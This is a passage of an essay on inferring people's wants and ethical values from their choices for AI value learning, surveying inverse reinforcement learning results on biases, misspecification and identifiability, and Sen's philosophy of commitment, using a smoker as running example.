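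Armstrong himself proposes using the judgements about mistakes that people already share. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, he observes that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias rather than a value. Such judgements also often seem to predict behaviour. One sign of a mistake is regret, which he mentions again in a later post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*. If the smoker says the next morning that she shouldn't have smoked, a program could treat the cigarette as a mistake and so reject κ = 1.

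This approach could catch errors that no modeller had thought to list, and it draws on knowledge that people use every day. But its justification depends on people's judgements, and they agree less about smoking, overwork or religious fasting than about anchoring. Regret can also mislead. The smoker may regret a cigarette only because a friend frowned at it, and feel nothing about one that harmed her baby. If she does regret smoking near the baby, she may think she did wrong, not just that she misjudged her own interests. A program that records her regret only as a sign that smoking turned out worse for her than she expected would fail to distinguish an ethical value from a preference.

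Many behavioural economists use a similar method. When someone's decisions conflict with defensible assumptions about rational choice, they treat the conflict as error and try to work out what the person would prefer without it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* critically examines this approach. The method is meant to keep preferences usable as a standard of welfare after experiments cast doubt on whether they are stable and independent of context. But removing the errors leaves a consistent set of preferences only if the person had one to begin with. There may be no such set if the smoker's wants really do change between Monday and Friday.

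### Christiano's argument

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that more data and faster computers would not make these assumptions unnecessary. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, a program has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thinks that even this problem remains wide open.

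Christiano's argument depends on what the inferred wants would be used for. An assistant that only needs to match a human expert can copy her, and a more accurate model of her makes a better copy. But an assistant that is supposed to do better than she does must sometimes act differently from her. Even a perfectly accurate model of the smoker's behaviour does not show where to depart from it. Any improvement must come from the part of the model that classes some behaviour as error. Christiano therefore calls this part, the error model, "the main affair".

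He sees no easy way to get a good error model. Machine learning normally selects the more accurate of two models, but models that place the error differently can be equally accurate, like those in the table. He also doesn't expect anyone to write a good error model by hand. Human decisions come from a tangle of processes shaped by evolution, and he thinks that describing how they depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than describing human behaviour completely. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, his best guess is something like reproductive success, which is not the goal that someone trying to help the smoker is looking for.

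Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour alone. Christiano allows the researcher to add assumptions but doubts, without offering a proof, that anyone knows which to add. He accepts that simple error models work well enough in narrow domains where people act roughly rationally, such as driving, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Better cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thinks it more likely to reveal that the question was not well defined. In that case, there would be no correct value of κ to discover, and choosing one would be a decision about how to treat the smoker.

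A reader of Christiano's post suggested that when someone's preferences are unclear, an assistant could protect her ability to choose, even if that means satisfying her preferences less fully. This seems sensible for many decisions, but it too is a normative assumption. It also gives little guidance about addiction, because the smoker may feel that having the packet in reach reduces her ability to choose.

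### How wrong the model can be

Nobody has a perfect model of human choice, so it matters how much harm an imperfect one does. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a model can be wrong about much more than rationality, including what a person was able to do and what she knew. If the smoker's lighter was empty on the tenth evening, a program that doesn't know this will infer that she decided to abstain. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a program that assumes she knew may infer that she wanted a walk.

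Values are even harder to infer when people follow long-term plans. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A program that models her as enjoying boredom will predict her correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A program that models her real goal could predict all 100, but a small error in how it models her work towards that goal could bring it below 99. Selecting for accuracy would then favour the absurd explanation. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to object that the details of how she works would reveal her goal and so favour the right explanation, but they warn that simple models have sometimes predicted better than models that represented the real mechanism.

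Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates. Suppose an observer assumes the Boltzmann rule, but the person actually follows some other rule, g. For each reward function she might have, g produces a policy π that gives every action at least a small probability. The observer has unlimited data and wants to infer a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Their Theorem 3.1 states that he is guaranteed to succeed if and only if, whatever she wants and whatever situation s she is in,

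argmax π(a | s) = argmax Q*(s, a).

Here "argmax" selects the action a with the highest value, and Q*(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in situation s and acts optimally from then on. The formula means that the best action must always be the one she is most likely to take.

An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule takes the most frequent action in each situation to be the best one. He recovers the right policy only if that action really is the best, in which case he does so even if he has misunderstood all the other frequencies.

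The theorem therefore allows for a lot of noise. If the smoker is better off smoking, her choices can be very erratic, provided she smokes more often than not. But if κ is 0.5, abstaining is better for her on reflection, and she still smokes nine times in ten. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will then infer the opposite of what she wants, and watching her for more evenings will only make him more certain. The assumption works only for people who resist temptation more often than they give in to it.

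There is less room for error if the inferred rewards must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer can then be wrong only about β. A wrong β multiplies every reward by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. It did matter in the example where a friend offered the smoker chocolate, because the chocolate's value did not come from her choices. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error.

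They also proved that an observer needs exactly the right discount factor to be sure of identifying the best policies. They presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct conclusions, but Skalse and Abate (2024) later showed, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount factor, they could not rule out a distance of 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

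The problem comes from rewards that cancel out over time. Suppose the smoker's discount factor is 0.9 per day, but the observer believes it is 0.91, and an action gives her a reward of 910 today and an unavoidable penalty of 1,000 tomorrow. The observer values this pair at 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so adding it to his account of her wants would not change the behaviour he expects, and he cannot rule it out. At her real discount factor, however, the pair is worth 910 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 10. If both amounts were a hundred times larger, it would be worth 1,000, enough to outweigh everything else she wants.

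Few people have wants like these, and a sensible prior would give them little weight. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid the result, but one would then have to ensure that the set still contained the true one. Their work concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that errors of this size are typical.

The same caution applies to another of their theorems, that a small change in observed behaviour can mean a very large change in inferred wants. This holds for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, including the Boltzmann model. With β = 1, someone with a reward gap of 0.01 in favour of smoking smokes 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the same gap against it smokes 49.75 per cent of the time. They want opposite things despite behaving almost identically, but mistaking one for the other would do little harm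 here because neither cares much.

### Acting on an incomplete answer

Some ambiguity remains even if everyone agrees on the planner. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied observers who watch several people with the same wants act in different environments. They proved that no number of such people is enough to determine the rewards if part of the situation changes regardless of what anyone does. The smoker can't affect the weather, for example, so her behaviour never reveals how much she dislikes cold evenings in themselves. Not knowing this can harm her only if an assistant gains control over something she could never control.

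More recent work asks how to act when several reward functions still fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most existing methods pick one of them arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest:

choose x to minimise the maximum of L(r, x) over all r in F,

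where F is the set of reward functions that fit the evidence, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true one. The smallest worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the evidence is for the task. If it is too large, one should gather more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

Suppose an assistant has to decide whether to hand the smoker a cigarette, and knows only that κ is between 0.5 and 1. The table then puts her balance on reflection between −0.6 and 2.2. Handing over the cigarette could leave her at most 0.6 worse off, while withholding it could leave her 2.2 worse off, so a cautious assistant hands it over. But if κ could be as low as 0.25, handing it over could leave her 6.2 worse off, and a cautious assistant would withhold it. The recommendation changes when the lowest possible κ falls below about 0.39. The method is a clear improvement because it replaces an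 arbitrary guess with a guarantee, but its recommendation still depends on the lower limit someone chooses for κ.

### Intervening instead of watching

All these observers only watch the person. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer can detect a bias by watching, and what he could learn by interfering. They study a user who repeatedly chooses between several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm succeeds with a fixed probability μ that she doesn't know. She learns from experience by Thompson sampling, which means she keeps a probability distribution for each arm's success rate, draws one value at random from each, and picks the arm with the highest draw. The observer sees which arms she picks but not whether they succeed.

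Suppose the user misperceives outcomes. She recognises a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. These probabilities stay the same whatever she believes, so Biechy and colleagues call the bias static. The success rate she experiences is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

If u = 0.9, v = 0.3 and μ = 0.5, then ν = 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6. A cigarette might calm the smoker on half of her stressful evenings, while she believes that it calms her on six in ten.

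Her actions follow exactly the same distribution as those of an unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs and for whom the cigarette really does work on six evenings in ten, if the unbiased user's other options also have the success rates that the biased user experiences. The two are equally likely to make any given first choice and, whatever they choose, equally likely to record a success. After the same record they have the same beliefs, so their next choices also have the same probabilities, and so on at every step. Watching actions alone therefore does not change the odds between the two explanations. In simulations, classifiers that examined up to 800 choices per user distinguished biased from unbiased users no better than chance.

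A static bias can even reverse the apparent ranking of the arms. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, an arm that succeeds 80 per cent of the time appears to succeed 40 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds 20 per cent of the time appears to succeed 70 per cent. The user will come to prefer the worse arm, and an observer who sees only her choices cannot tell that it is worse. An observer who also saw the real outcomes might be able to tell, and in many practical settings he could see some of them.

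Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias. In their model, the user always notices when an arm succeeds, but the more she expects it to succeed, the less likely she is to notice when it fails. The probability that she notices a failure is at most C(1 − m)^p, where m is the success rate she expects, C is positive and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, a user who expects success 90 per cent of the time notices at most one failure in a hundred. A user with this bias may stay with an inferior arm for ever. In one simulation with four arms, such users lost 17 times as much reward over 1,000 choices as unbiased users did.

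An observer can expose confirmation bias by making an arm fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on the arm, but a biased user who is already confident in it explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the user is confident enough at the start, a finite run of forced failures can distinguish the two types with an arbitrarily small chance of error. In simulations, the types became almost fully distinguishable after 16 rounds when the observer dictated the choices and after 27 when users chose freely, compared with a guaranteed bound of 260.

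Forced failures do not expose every static bias. If v = 0, the user may overlook some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. She and her unbiased counterpart therefore see every forced failure the same way and remain indistinguishable. If v is greater than 0, the two are no longer equivalent. With v = 0.3, she would mistake about three in ten forced failures for successes, while her counterpart would mistake none. The paper does not establish which interventions would reliably identify such a bias, or whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

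Practical obstacles also remain. Biechy and colleagues tested their theory on simulated users, and warn that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real people or drive them away. They think experimenters should never fabricate outcomes and should get people's consent for any such test. They add that identifying a bias does not correct it.

The test also assumes that both kinds of user want what the experimenter counts as success. Suppose someone secretly gave the smoker nicotine-free cigarettes for a few weeks and she kept smoking as before. She might not have noticed that they no longer calmed her, or she might smoke for the taste or for ten minutes alone on the balcony. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers such experiments too, since swapping her cigarettes only puts her in one more situation. Experiments can distinguish between the explanations an observer has chosen to consider, but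 he still has to decide beforehand what she might want.

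## Simulations and experiments on inferring wants from biased choices

Once a researcher has decided which errors people might make, a program can search for the combination of wants and errors that best explains what someone did. Researchers have mostly tried this on simulated people whose wants are already known.

### One detour past a donut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) mention someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. They point out that a model could predict her behaviour very well without identifying what she values. The simulated people in their paper face a simpler problem: choosing where to eat as they walk through a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain.

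Some of these walkers discount hyperbolically. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures their impatience. If the steps are days and k = 1, a walker prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money counts as $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, then switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. A naive discounter doesn't foresee this switch, because she expects her later self to weigh rewards as she does now. A sophisticated discounter predicts her later choices correctly and plans around them.

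Suppose a donut is worth 10, a café meal is worth 30 and k = 1. The nearer donut shop is 3 steps from the start. The farther one is 4 steps away, on the short route to the café. That route takes 7 steps, and a detour that avoids the donut shops takes 9.

| Destination | Value seen from the start | Value seen from the farther donut shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 2.5 | |
| Farther donut shop | 2 | 10 |
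| Café by the short route | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Café by the detour | 3 | |

The naive walker sets off for the café by the short route, but at the donut shop's door she wants the donut more and goes in. The sophisticated walker knows she would give in too, so she takes the detour. With these distances, she would take it only if the café were worth between 25 and 40 to her. Below 25 she would go to the nearer donut shop, and above 40 she could take the short route and walk past the donuts. A single detour is therefore evidence both that she prefers the café by a wide margin and that she has trouble resisting donuts.

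The program that Evans and colleagues wrote isn't given k or anything else about the walker. It applies Bayes' rule to all the unknowns together: the value of each eating place, the walker's beliefs about which are open, whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all, her k, and how noisy her choices are. The prior for each is uniform over a limited range. When a walker heads for the café and ends up with a donut, the program infers that either she is naive or her choices are very noisy. When she takes the detour, a false belief is another possible explanation, because the detour leads past the noodle shop and she may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed.

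In Evans and colleagues' most telling example, the program is given three trips by the same walker. She eats donuts on two, including one when a road is closed, and takes the detour to the café on the third. The program assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, even though she chose donuts more often, and the probability is higher if its prior makes very noisy choices unlikely. A program that doesn't allow for impatience infers that she prefers donuts and attributes the detour to noise.

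The smoker would give similar evidence if she walked home the long way one evening to avoid the tobacconist. Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she enjoys smoking and chooses with some noise, and a 20 per cent chance that she wants to quit but gives in when cigarettes are at hand. Both explanations predict that she smokes nine times in ten at home, so watching her there doesn't change the odds. But if someone who enjoys smoking would take the long way on 5 per cent of evenings, and someone who wants to quit would take it on 60 per cent, that one walk raises the probability that she wants to quit from 20 to 75 per cent.

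Evans and colleagues then asked people to make the same inferences. They showed 120 people a walker who had already gone straight to the café twice. When she next took the detour or ended up with a donut, people rated temptation as the best explanation. Another 71 people saw one of the two walks with no history and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned simple preferences and false beliefs, such as thinking the noodle shop was open when it was closed, more often than temptation. The program's three most probable kinds of explanation were also the three that people gave most often. So a detour is fairly weak evidence of temptation for someone who knows nothing else about the walker.

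Another 50 people saw the three trips, and 54 per cent inferred that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreeing with the program's 0.59. They give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, though the usual 95 per cent margin for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14. With either margin, the result is compatible with an even split. But it does show that many people don't assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

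### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Evans and colleagues had to list the possible errors beforehand. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn them from data. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes too late. She underestimated the work, as people often do. A program that attributes her lateness to impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant that acted on this could delete her draft so she could enjoy writing it again.

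Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem meant that Shah and colleagues couldn't do without assumptions entirely. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They then tried two ways of excluding planners that reverse or ignore a person's wants:

- The program knows what the person wants in some tasks. It trains a neural network to turn those wants into the behaviour it observes, then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour in the other tasks.
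- The person is close to optimal. The program first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One type planned optimally. The other five were naive discounters, sophisticated discounters, people who looked only a few steps ahead, and people who were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each type also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule. The program received 8,000 demonstrations and, in the version with known wants, the rewards for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues then had an optimal planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it collected.

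The table gives the results as percentages of that maximum. The averages for the noise-free and noisy demonstrators come from Shah and colleagues' figures for each demonstrator.

| How the program treats the planner | Noise-free | Noisy | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network learned from tasks with known wants | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
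| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choice | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one, provided that the program used a neural network in both cases. But a network only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, compared with 86.9 and 88.5 per cent for the two learned networks. Shah and colleagues called their findings "mixed" and concluded that the approximation reduced performance far more than learning improved it. They recommended that, for the foreseeable future, researchers combine learning from data with what psychologists know about human biases.

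Their figures support this verdict for the six noise-free demonstrators. The exact planner did better than either learned network on all six, although it was wrong about the biases of five. With noisy demonstrators it often failed badly. It recovered only 8.7 per cent of the reward from a Boltzmann chooser with no other bias, while both learned networks recovered over 90 per cent. An exact planner that expected noise might have done well on both groups, but Shah and colleagues do not report testing one.

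It was essential to assume that the demonstrators were near-optimal. When the program trained the network and the rewards together without starting from an optimal planner, it recovered only 2.6 per cent of the reward. The assumption was roughly true of most of the demonstrators, who reached their goals fairly efficiently.

### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a program given a person's bias in advance can sometimes learn more about her wants from her choices than it could if she were perfectly rational. A biased person's behaviour may vary with the strength of her wants, whereas a rational person does the same thing whether she wants something a little or a lot.

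Their simplest proof involves two options. Suppose smoking is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 more to the smoker than abstaining, and an observer considers each equally likely. If she always chose the better option, she would smoke every time in all four cases, so watching her would not reveal which was true. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she smokes about 73, 88, 95 or 98 per cent of the time, and an observer who watches long enough to learn her exact rate can tell which case is true.

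Chan and colleagues measure the difference by mutual information, the amount by which knowing someone's policy π reduces uncertainty about her reward θ:

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π).

H measures uncertainty, here in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so identifying which of four equally likely rewards the smoker has takes 2 bits. The perfectly rational smoker's policy provides neither bit. The Boltzmann smoker's policy provides both, but only if the observer already knows β.

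Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into a lane between two other cars. The program was given how far ahead she planned and had to infer which of four levels described how much she cared about speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way however much she cared about speed. When she planned only three or five steps ahead and cared enough about speed, she left the road to overtake the car in front. The program's average score was equivalent to giving the true level a probability of one half for a three-step planner and one quarter, the same as guessing, for a seven-step planner.

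They tested a wider range of errors in small, randomly generated worlds, including optimism, an illusion of control, impatience and an exaggerated dislike of losses. Every type except the last was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength, but many strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. Certain biases can therefore make people's wants easier to infer, but the finding doesn't mean that a typical bias does.

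A program that assumes the wrong bias can do much worse. When Chan and colleagues had it assume Boltzmann choice for people with other biases, its conclusions were sometimes less accurate than if it had no data on their choices. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The program assumes she knows about both, so it infers that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

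They also found that assuming the correct type of bias at the wrong strength, or confusing two forms of short-sightedness, often worked much better than assuming Boltzmann choice. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to use rough findings from psychology. But a rough estimate may not be enough in close cases such as the smoker's, where a small change in κ can reverse the conclusion.

Chan and colleagues think it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them rational. They suggest training people to act irrationally when they demonstrate a task for a robot, so that the robot learns more. They have not tried this with real people, who might not follow the instructions accurately.

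### Overlooking things and learning from experience

More recent work considers cases where a person acts against her own interests because she hasn't noticed something or hasn't yet found out what she likes, rather than because she has miscalculated.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study limited attention by assuming that a driver plans using a simplified picture of the road. She tends to choose a picture that contains few objects but still leads to good decisions, so she ignores a parked car that doesn't affect overtaking. She may also be biased towards noticing or ignoring certain things. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may pay little attention to ice. Their program is given the driver's rewards and tries to infer her attentional biases, which is the reverse of the usual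 problem.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases, each of whom played a simple driving game 125 times. Drivers earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carried no penalty but made the car slip sideways 40 per cent of the time. The program estimated the drivers' biases about ice and cones well, but was less accurate about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even drivers with a bias to ignore parked cars usually attend to them, so the bias has little effect on what they do.

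They then gave 100 drives by someone who tended to overlook ice to an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumed that she saw everything. To make the task easier, they supplied her true rewards and let the program add a bonus for driving on ice. It still reproduced her driving poorly. She had crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the program's version of her mostly crossed only the first, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Modelling her as liking ice was therefore a poor substitute for modelling her as overlooking it, at least in this scenario, which Banerjee and colleagues chose to show that such failures are possible.

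Finally, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers with different biases in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, where the other cars followed paths that real people had driven. They recovered the biases reliably from 80 drives each, about 12 minutes of driving. Their next steps include testing on human behaviour and inferring rewards and attention jointly. The smoker's case would need joint inference, because an observer who saw her light up beside the cot would want to know whether she had forgotten that the baby was there or knew and didn't mind.

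Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still discovering what they like in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. For instance, a film service may watch someone try several genres before she finds that she prefers thrillers. In their set-up, a learner chooses repeatedly and experiences the rewards, while a predictor sees only her choices. They prove what the predictor can infer under two assumptions about how the learner learns.

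Under the weaker assumption, the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that her average shortfall per choice, compared with always taking the best option, tends to zero. If her total shortfall after T choices is at most √T, for example, the average is at most 0.1 over 100 choices and 0.01 over 10,000. A predictor can then do almost as well as she does by assuming that whatever she chose last is best.

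But the predictor can't learn how much she values the other options. Suppose she watches a thriller every time. She might love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she might like all films equally. She makes the same choices in both cases, with no regret, so no method can tell them apart. If the predictor favours one case, its error in the other grows in proportion to the number of films she watches.

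Under the stronger assumption, she follows the Boltzmann rule at every stage, using estimates of the rewards that become more accurate as she learns. Her less favoured choices then carry information. The predictor counts how often she has chosen each option so far, p(a), and converts these frequencies into rewards:

R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average of log p over all options).

This version fixes the sum of the rewards at zero. For a smoker with β = 1 who smokes nine times in ten, it gives about 1.1 for smoking and −1.1 for abstaining, again a gap of 2.2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper limit on the predictor's total error, counted from when she has tried every option. If her total error grows like √T and no option becomes vanishingly rare, the predictor's grows only slightly faster, so its average error tends to zero. Here too, the predictor must know β beforehand.

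The results are purely mathematical, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would need to estimate the value of her actions more accurately than real people can. Both assumptions also imply that systematic errors fade with experience. Under either assumption, a new smoker's choices could be mistakes made while she finds out whether she likes smoking. But if she still smoked nine times in ten after twenty years, a predictor using either assumption would infer that smoking was best for her, because neither assumption allows for someone who knows what is better and keeps failing to do it.

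### How to check an inferred reward

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true reward because they chose it, but nobody knows a real person's true reward. Chan and colleagues consider asking people for both their behaviour and their reward functions, then testing whether a program can infer the rewards from the behaviour. But the experimenters would first have to work out the rewards from what people did or said, which requires assumptions about the biases that affect both. If those assumptions were wrong, the experimenters would unknowingly test the program against the wrong rewards.

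Simulations can show that an inference is possible under certain assumptions, and how badly it goes wrong when one of them is false. A method's failure in simulation is often more informative than its success. If a method misreads a short-sighted walker on a small grid, even with unlimited computing power and no measurement error, there is little reason to trust it in harder cases. Success shows only that the method works for simulated people built to the experimenter's design. Shah and colleagues, for example, simulated demonstrators that plan the same way on every grid, but note that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

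When studying real people, researchers can compare a program's conclusions with other people's, as Evans and colleagues did. This is a reasonable test of whether the program interprets behaviour as people ordinarily do, and most people are good at judging why someone walked past a donut shop. But the judges, like the smoker's neighbours, may agree only because they share a false assumption. Evans and colleagues also call for another standard besides human judgement.

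The other common check is whether a program predicts what someone does next, but Shah and colleagues' results show that this can be very misleading. They tested how well each program predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. The program that started without a near-optimal planner predicted 72.4 per cent of the moves, more than any other, yet it had recovered only 2.6 per cent of the reward. The exact planner predicted only 25.7 per cent of the moves but had recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward. Several moves are often equally good, so a program can have the right goal for someone and still predict the wrong next step. A flexible planner can also fit her moves very well using rewards unrelated to her aims. A researcher who saw only the moves, as with a real person, would have picked one of the two worst programs for recovering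 her wants.

Even perfect inference in these simulations would recover only wants. The simulated walkers value donuts and café meals to different degrees, and some fail to keep their plans, but none thinks eating a donut is wrong. A researcher could add a penalty for eating one, but a large enough reward could outweigh it, whereas a person may still judge an act wrong however much she wants to do it.

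## Philosophical arguments from weakness of will and moral commitment

Suppose a program removed every bias from the smoker's record and worked out what she would choose with full information, a clear head and no craving. Whether the result would include her ethical values depends partly on what "preference" means. Economists use the word for a person's choices, for whatever motives lie behind them, and for her welfare. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* traces these three uses to Sen's 1973 article *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. Sen worried most about inferring welfare from choice, because someone can freely choose a thing that does her no good.

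### Three reasons to step outside

A smoker takes her cigarette out to the balcony instead of lighting it beside a baby's cot. Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) suggests two explanations. She acts from sympathy if the baby's cough upsets her and going outside spares her that distress. She acts from commitment if she expects to be less comfortable outside but goes because she thinks it wrong to smoke near a baby. She may also be following a convention in her building, without any view of her own. All three explanations fit what she did, but only commitment requires her to hold an ethical value.

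Sen defines commitment by expected welfare. A person acts from commitment if she chooses an option she believes will leave her worse off than another open to her. He then widens the definition to cover someone for whom the right act is also the most pleasant, provided that in some other circumstances she would have done it even though it left her worse off. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in a person's reason for acting, not in the welfare she expects. This seems right. If a smoker would lie awake with guilt after smoking by a baby's cot, going outside is best for her whether she does it to do right or to get some sleep, and only her reason distinguishes the two cases.

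Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large apple. When A protests, B asks which one he would have taken. A says the small one, and B replies that A has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. If A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought he should. Anger is behaviour too, but we can infer his motive from it only because we already know what people get angry about.

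A longer record of the smoker's behaviour can make some explanations more likely than others. If she goes outside when nobody else is at home, the neighbours' opinion probably isn't her reason. If she does so while wearing headphones that would drown out any cough, sympathy becomes somewhat less likely. But these inferences depend on guesses about what upsets her, and just the idea of smoke near the cot might do so. An observer can always count her conviction as another source of discomfort, and then sympathy can explain whatever she does. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's conclusion that evidence for commitment "cannot be sought in the mere observation of actual choices" and must include introspection and discussion.

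Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, applies a similar argument to the consistency tests on which revealed preference depends. Suppose a polite guest declines the last apple in a bowl, but takes one when the bowl holds two. By the usual standard her choices are inconsistent, because adding a second apple should not make her take one she would otherwise refuse. The inconsistency disappears once we know that she never takes the last of anything. Sen argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. A programmer could remove the inconsistency by including the number of apples in the description of the guest's situation, but someone has to know that the number matters. If the description includes everything that might matter, no pattern of choices counts as inconsistent.

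Sen (2005) later went further in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, arguing that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. The philosopher Philip Pettit found this hard to accept, because an intentional action seems by definition to serve one of the person's goals. Pettit is probably right if "goal" is used in its widest sense, since the smoker who follows a rule against smoking indoors has the goal of keeping to the rule. But if following any rule can count as a goal, we can't tell from the fact that she pursues her goals whether she treats the baby's lungs as one consideration among many or as a limit on what she may do.

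Sen accepts that commitment matters little when people buy groceries, but he thinks it matters more when they work without close supervision, vote, or pay for things they share, such as roads. He also mocks the idea that people answer questions only to their own advantage. In his example, a stranger asks a man the way to the railway station. The man points to the post office and asks him to post a letter on the way, and the stranger agrees, intending to open it and look for valuables.

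### Choice, belief and the total ranking

The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises a different objection to inferring preferences from choices, which is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo takes poison because he believes that Juliet is dead, so his choice does not reveal that he prefers death to a life with her. An observer who knows any two of a person's beliefs, preferences and action can often infer the third, but cannot infer both the beliefs and the preferences from the action alone. Some preferences never show in choices, and Hausman gives the example of preferring peace to war in the twenty-third century.

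Hausman wants economists to reserve the word "preference" for a ranking of options all things considered. This weakens Sen's claim that commitment makes people choose against their preferences. The claim holds if a preference is an expectation of being better off, which is how Sen used the word in 1977. But if the ranking already includes the smoker's conviction about the cot, then she prefers the balcony, all things considered, and the claim fails because she is acting on her preference.

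Hausman's usage is clearer, but it makes the ranking less informative about ethics. The smoker ranks the balcony first whether her reason is love, duty or good manners. A program that recovered her total ranking perfectly would have learned the combined effect of everything that moves her, but not which part she regards as a standard for her conduct. It could predict what she does in the evenings without knowing this, but it would need to know if she asked for help in living up to her own standards.

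### Rankings of rankings

Sen's remedy was to attribute more than one ranking to each person. John Harsanyi had already distinguished a person's subjective preferences from her ethical ones, which she forms when she considers everyone's interests impartially. Sen thought two rankings were too few, because someone may act for the sake of her neighbourhood or her class, which is neither self-interest nor impartial concern for all. He proposed representing a morality by a meta-ranking, which orders different rankings of actions by how moral each ranking is.

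Here is how the smoker might rank three ways of spending the same mild evening.

| Ranking | What it represents | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | What she thinks most moral | No cigarette | Balcony | By the cot |
| C | What she actually chooses | Balcony | No cigarette | By the cot |
| A | Her welfare, including distress at the baby's cough | Balcony | By the cot | No cigarette |
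| B | Her welfare, ignoring that distress | By the cot | Balcony | No cigarette |

Her morality might order these M, C, A, B, which would mean that she falls short of her ideal but does better than she would by pursuing her own welfare. In this example, each ranking after M reverses one more pair of M's options than the ranking before it, though Sen doesn't require that pattern. He points out that observing someone's choices can reveal at most C, so the observer would need to ask her about the others.

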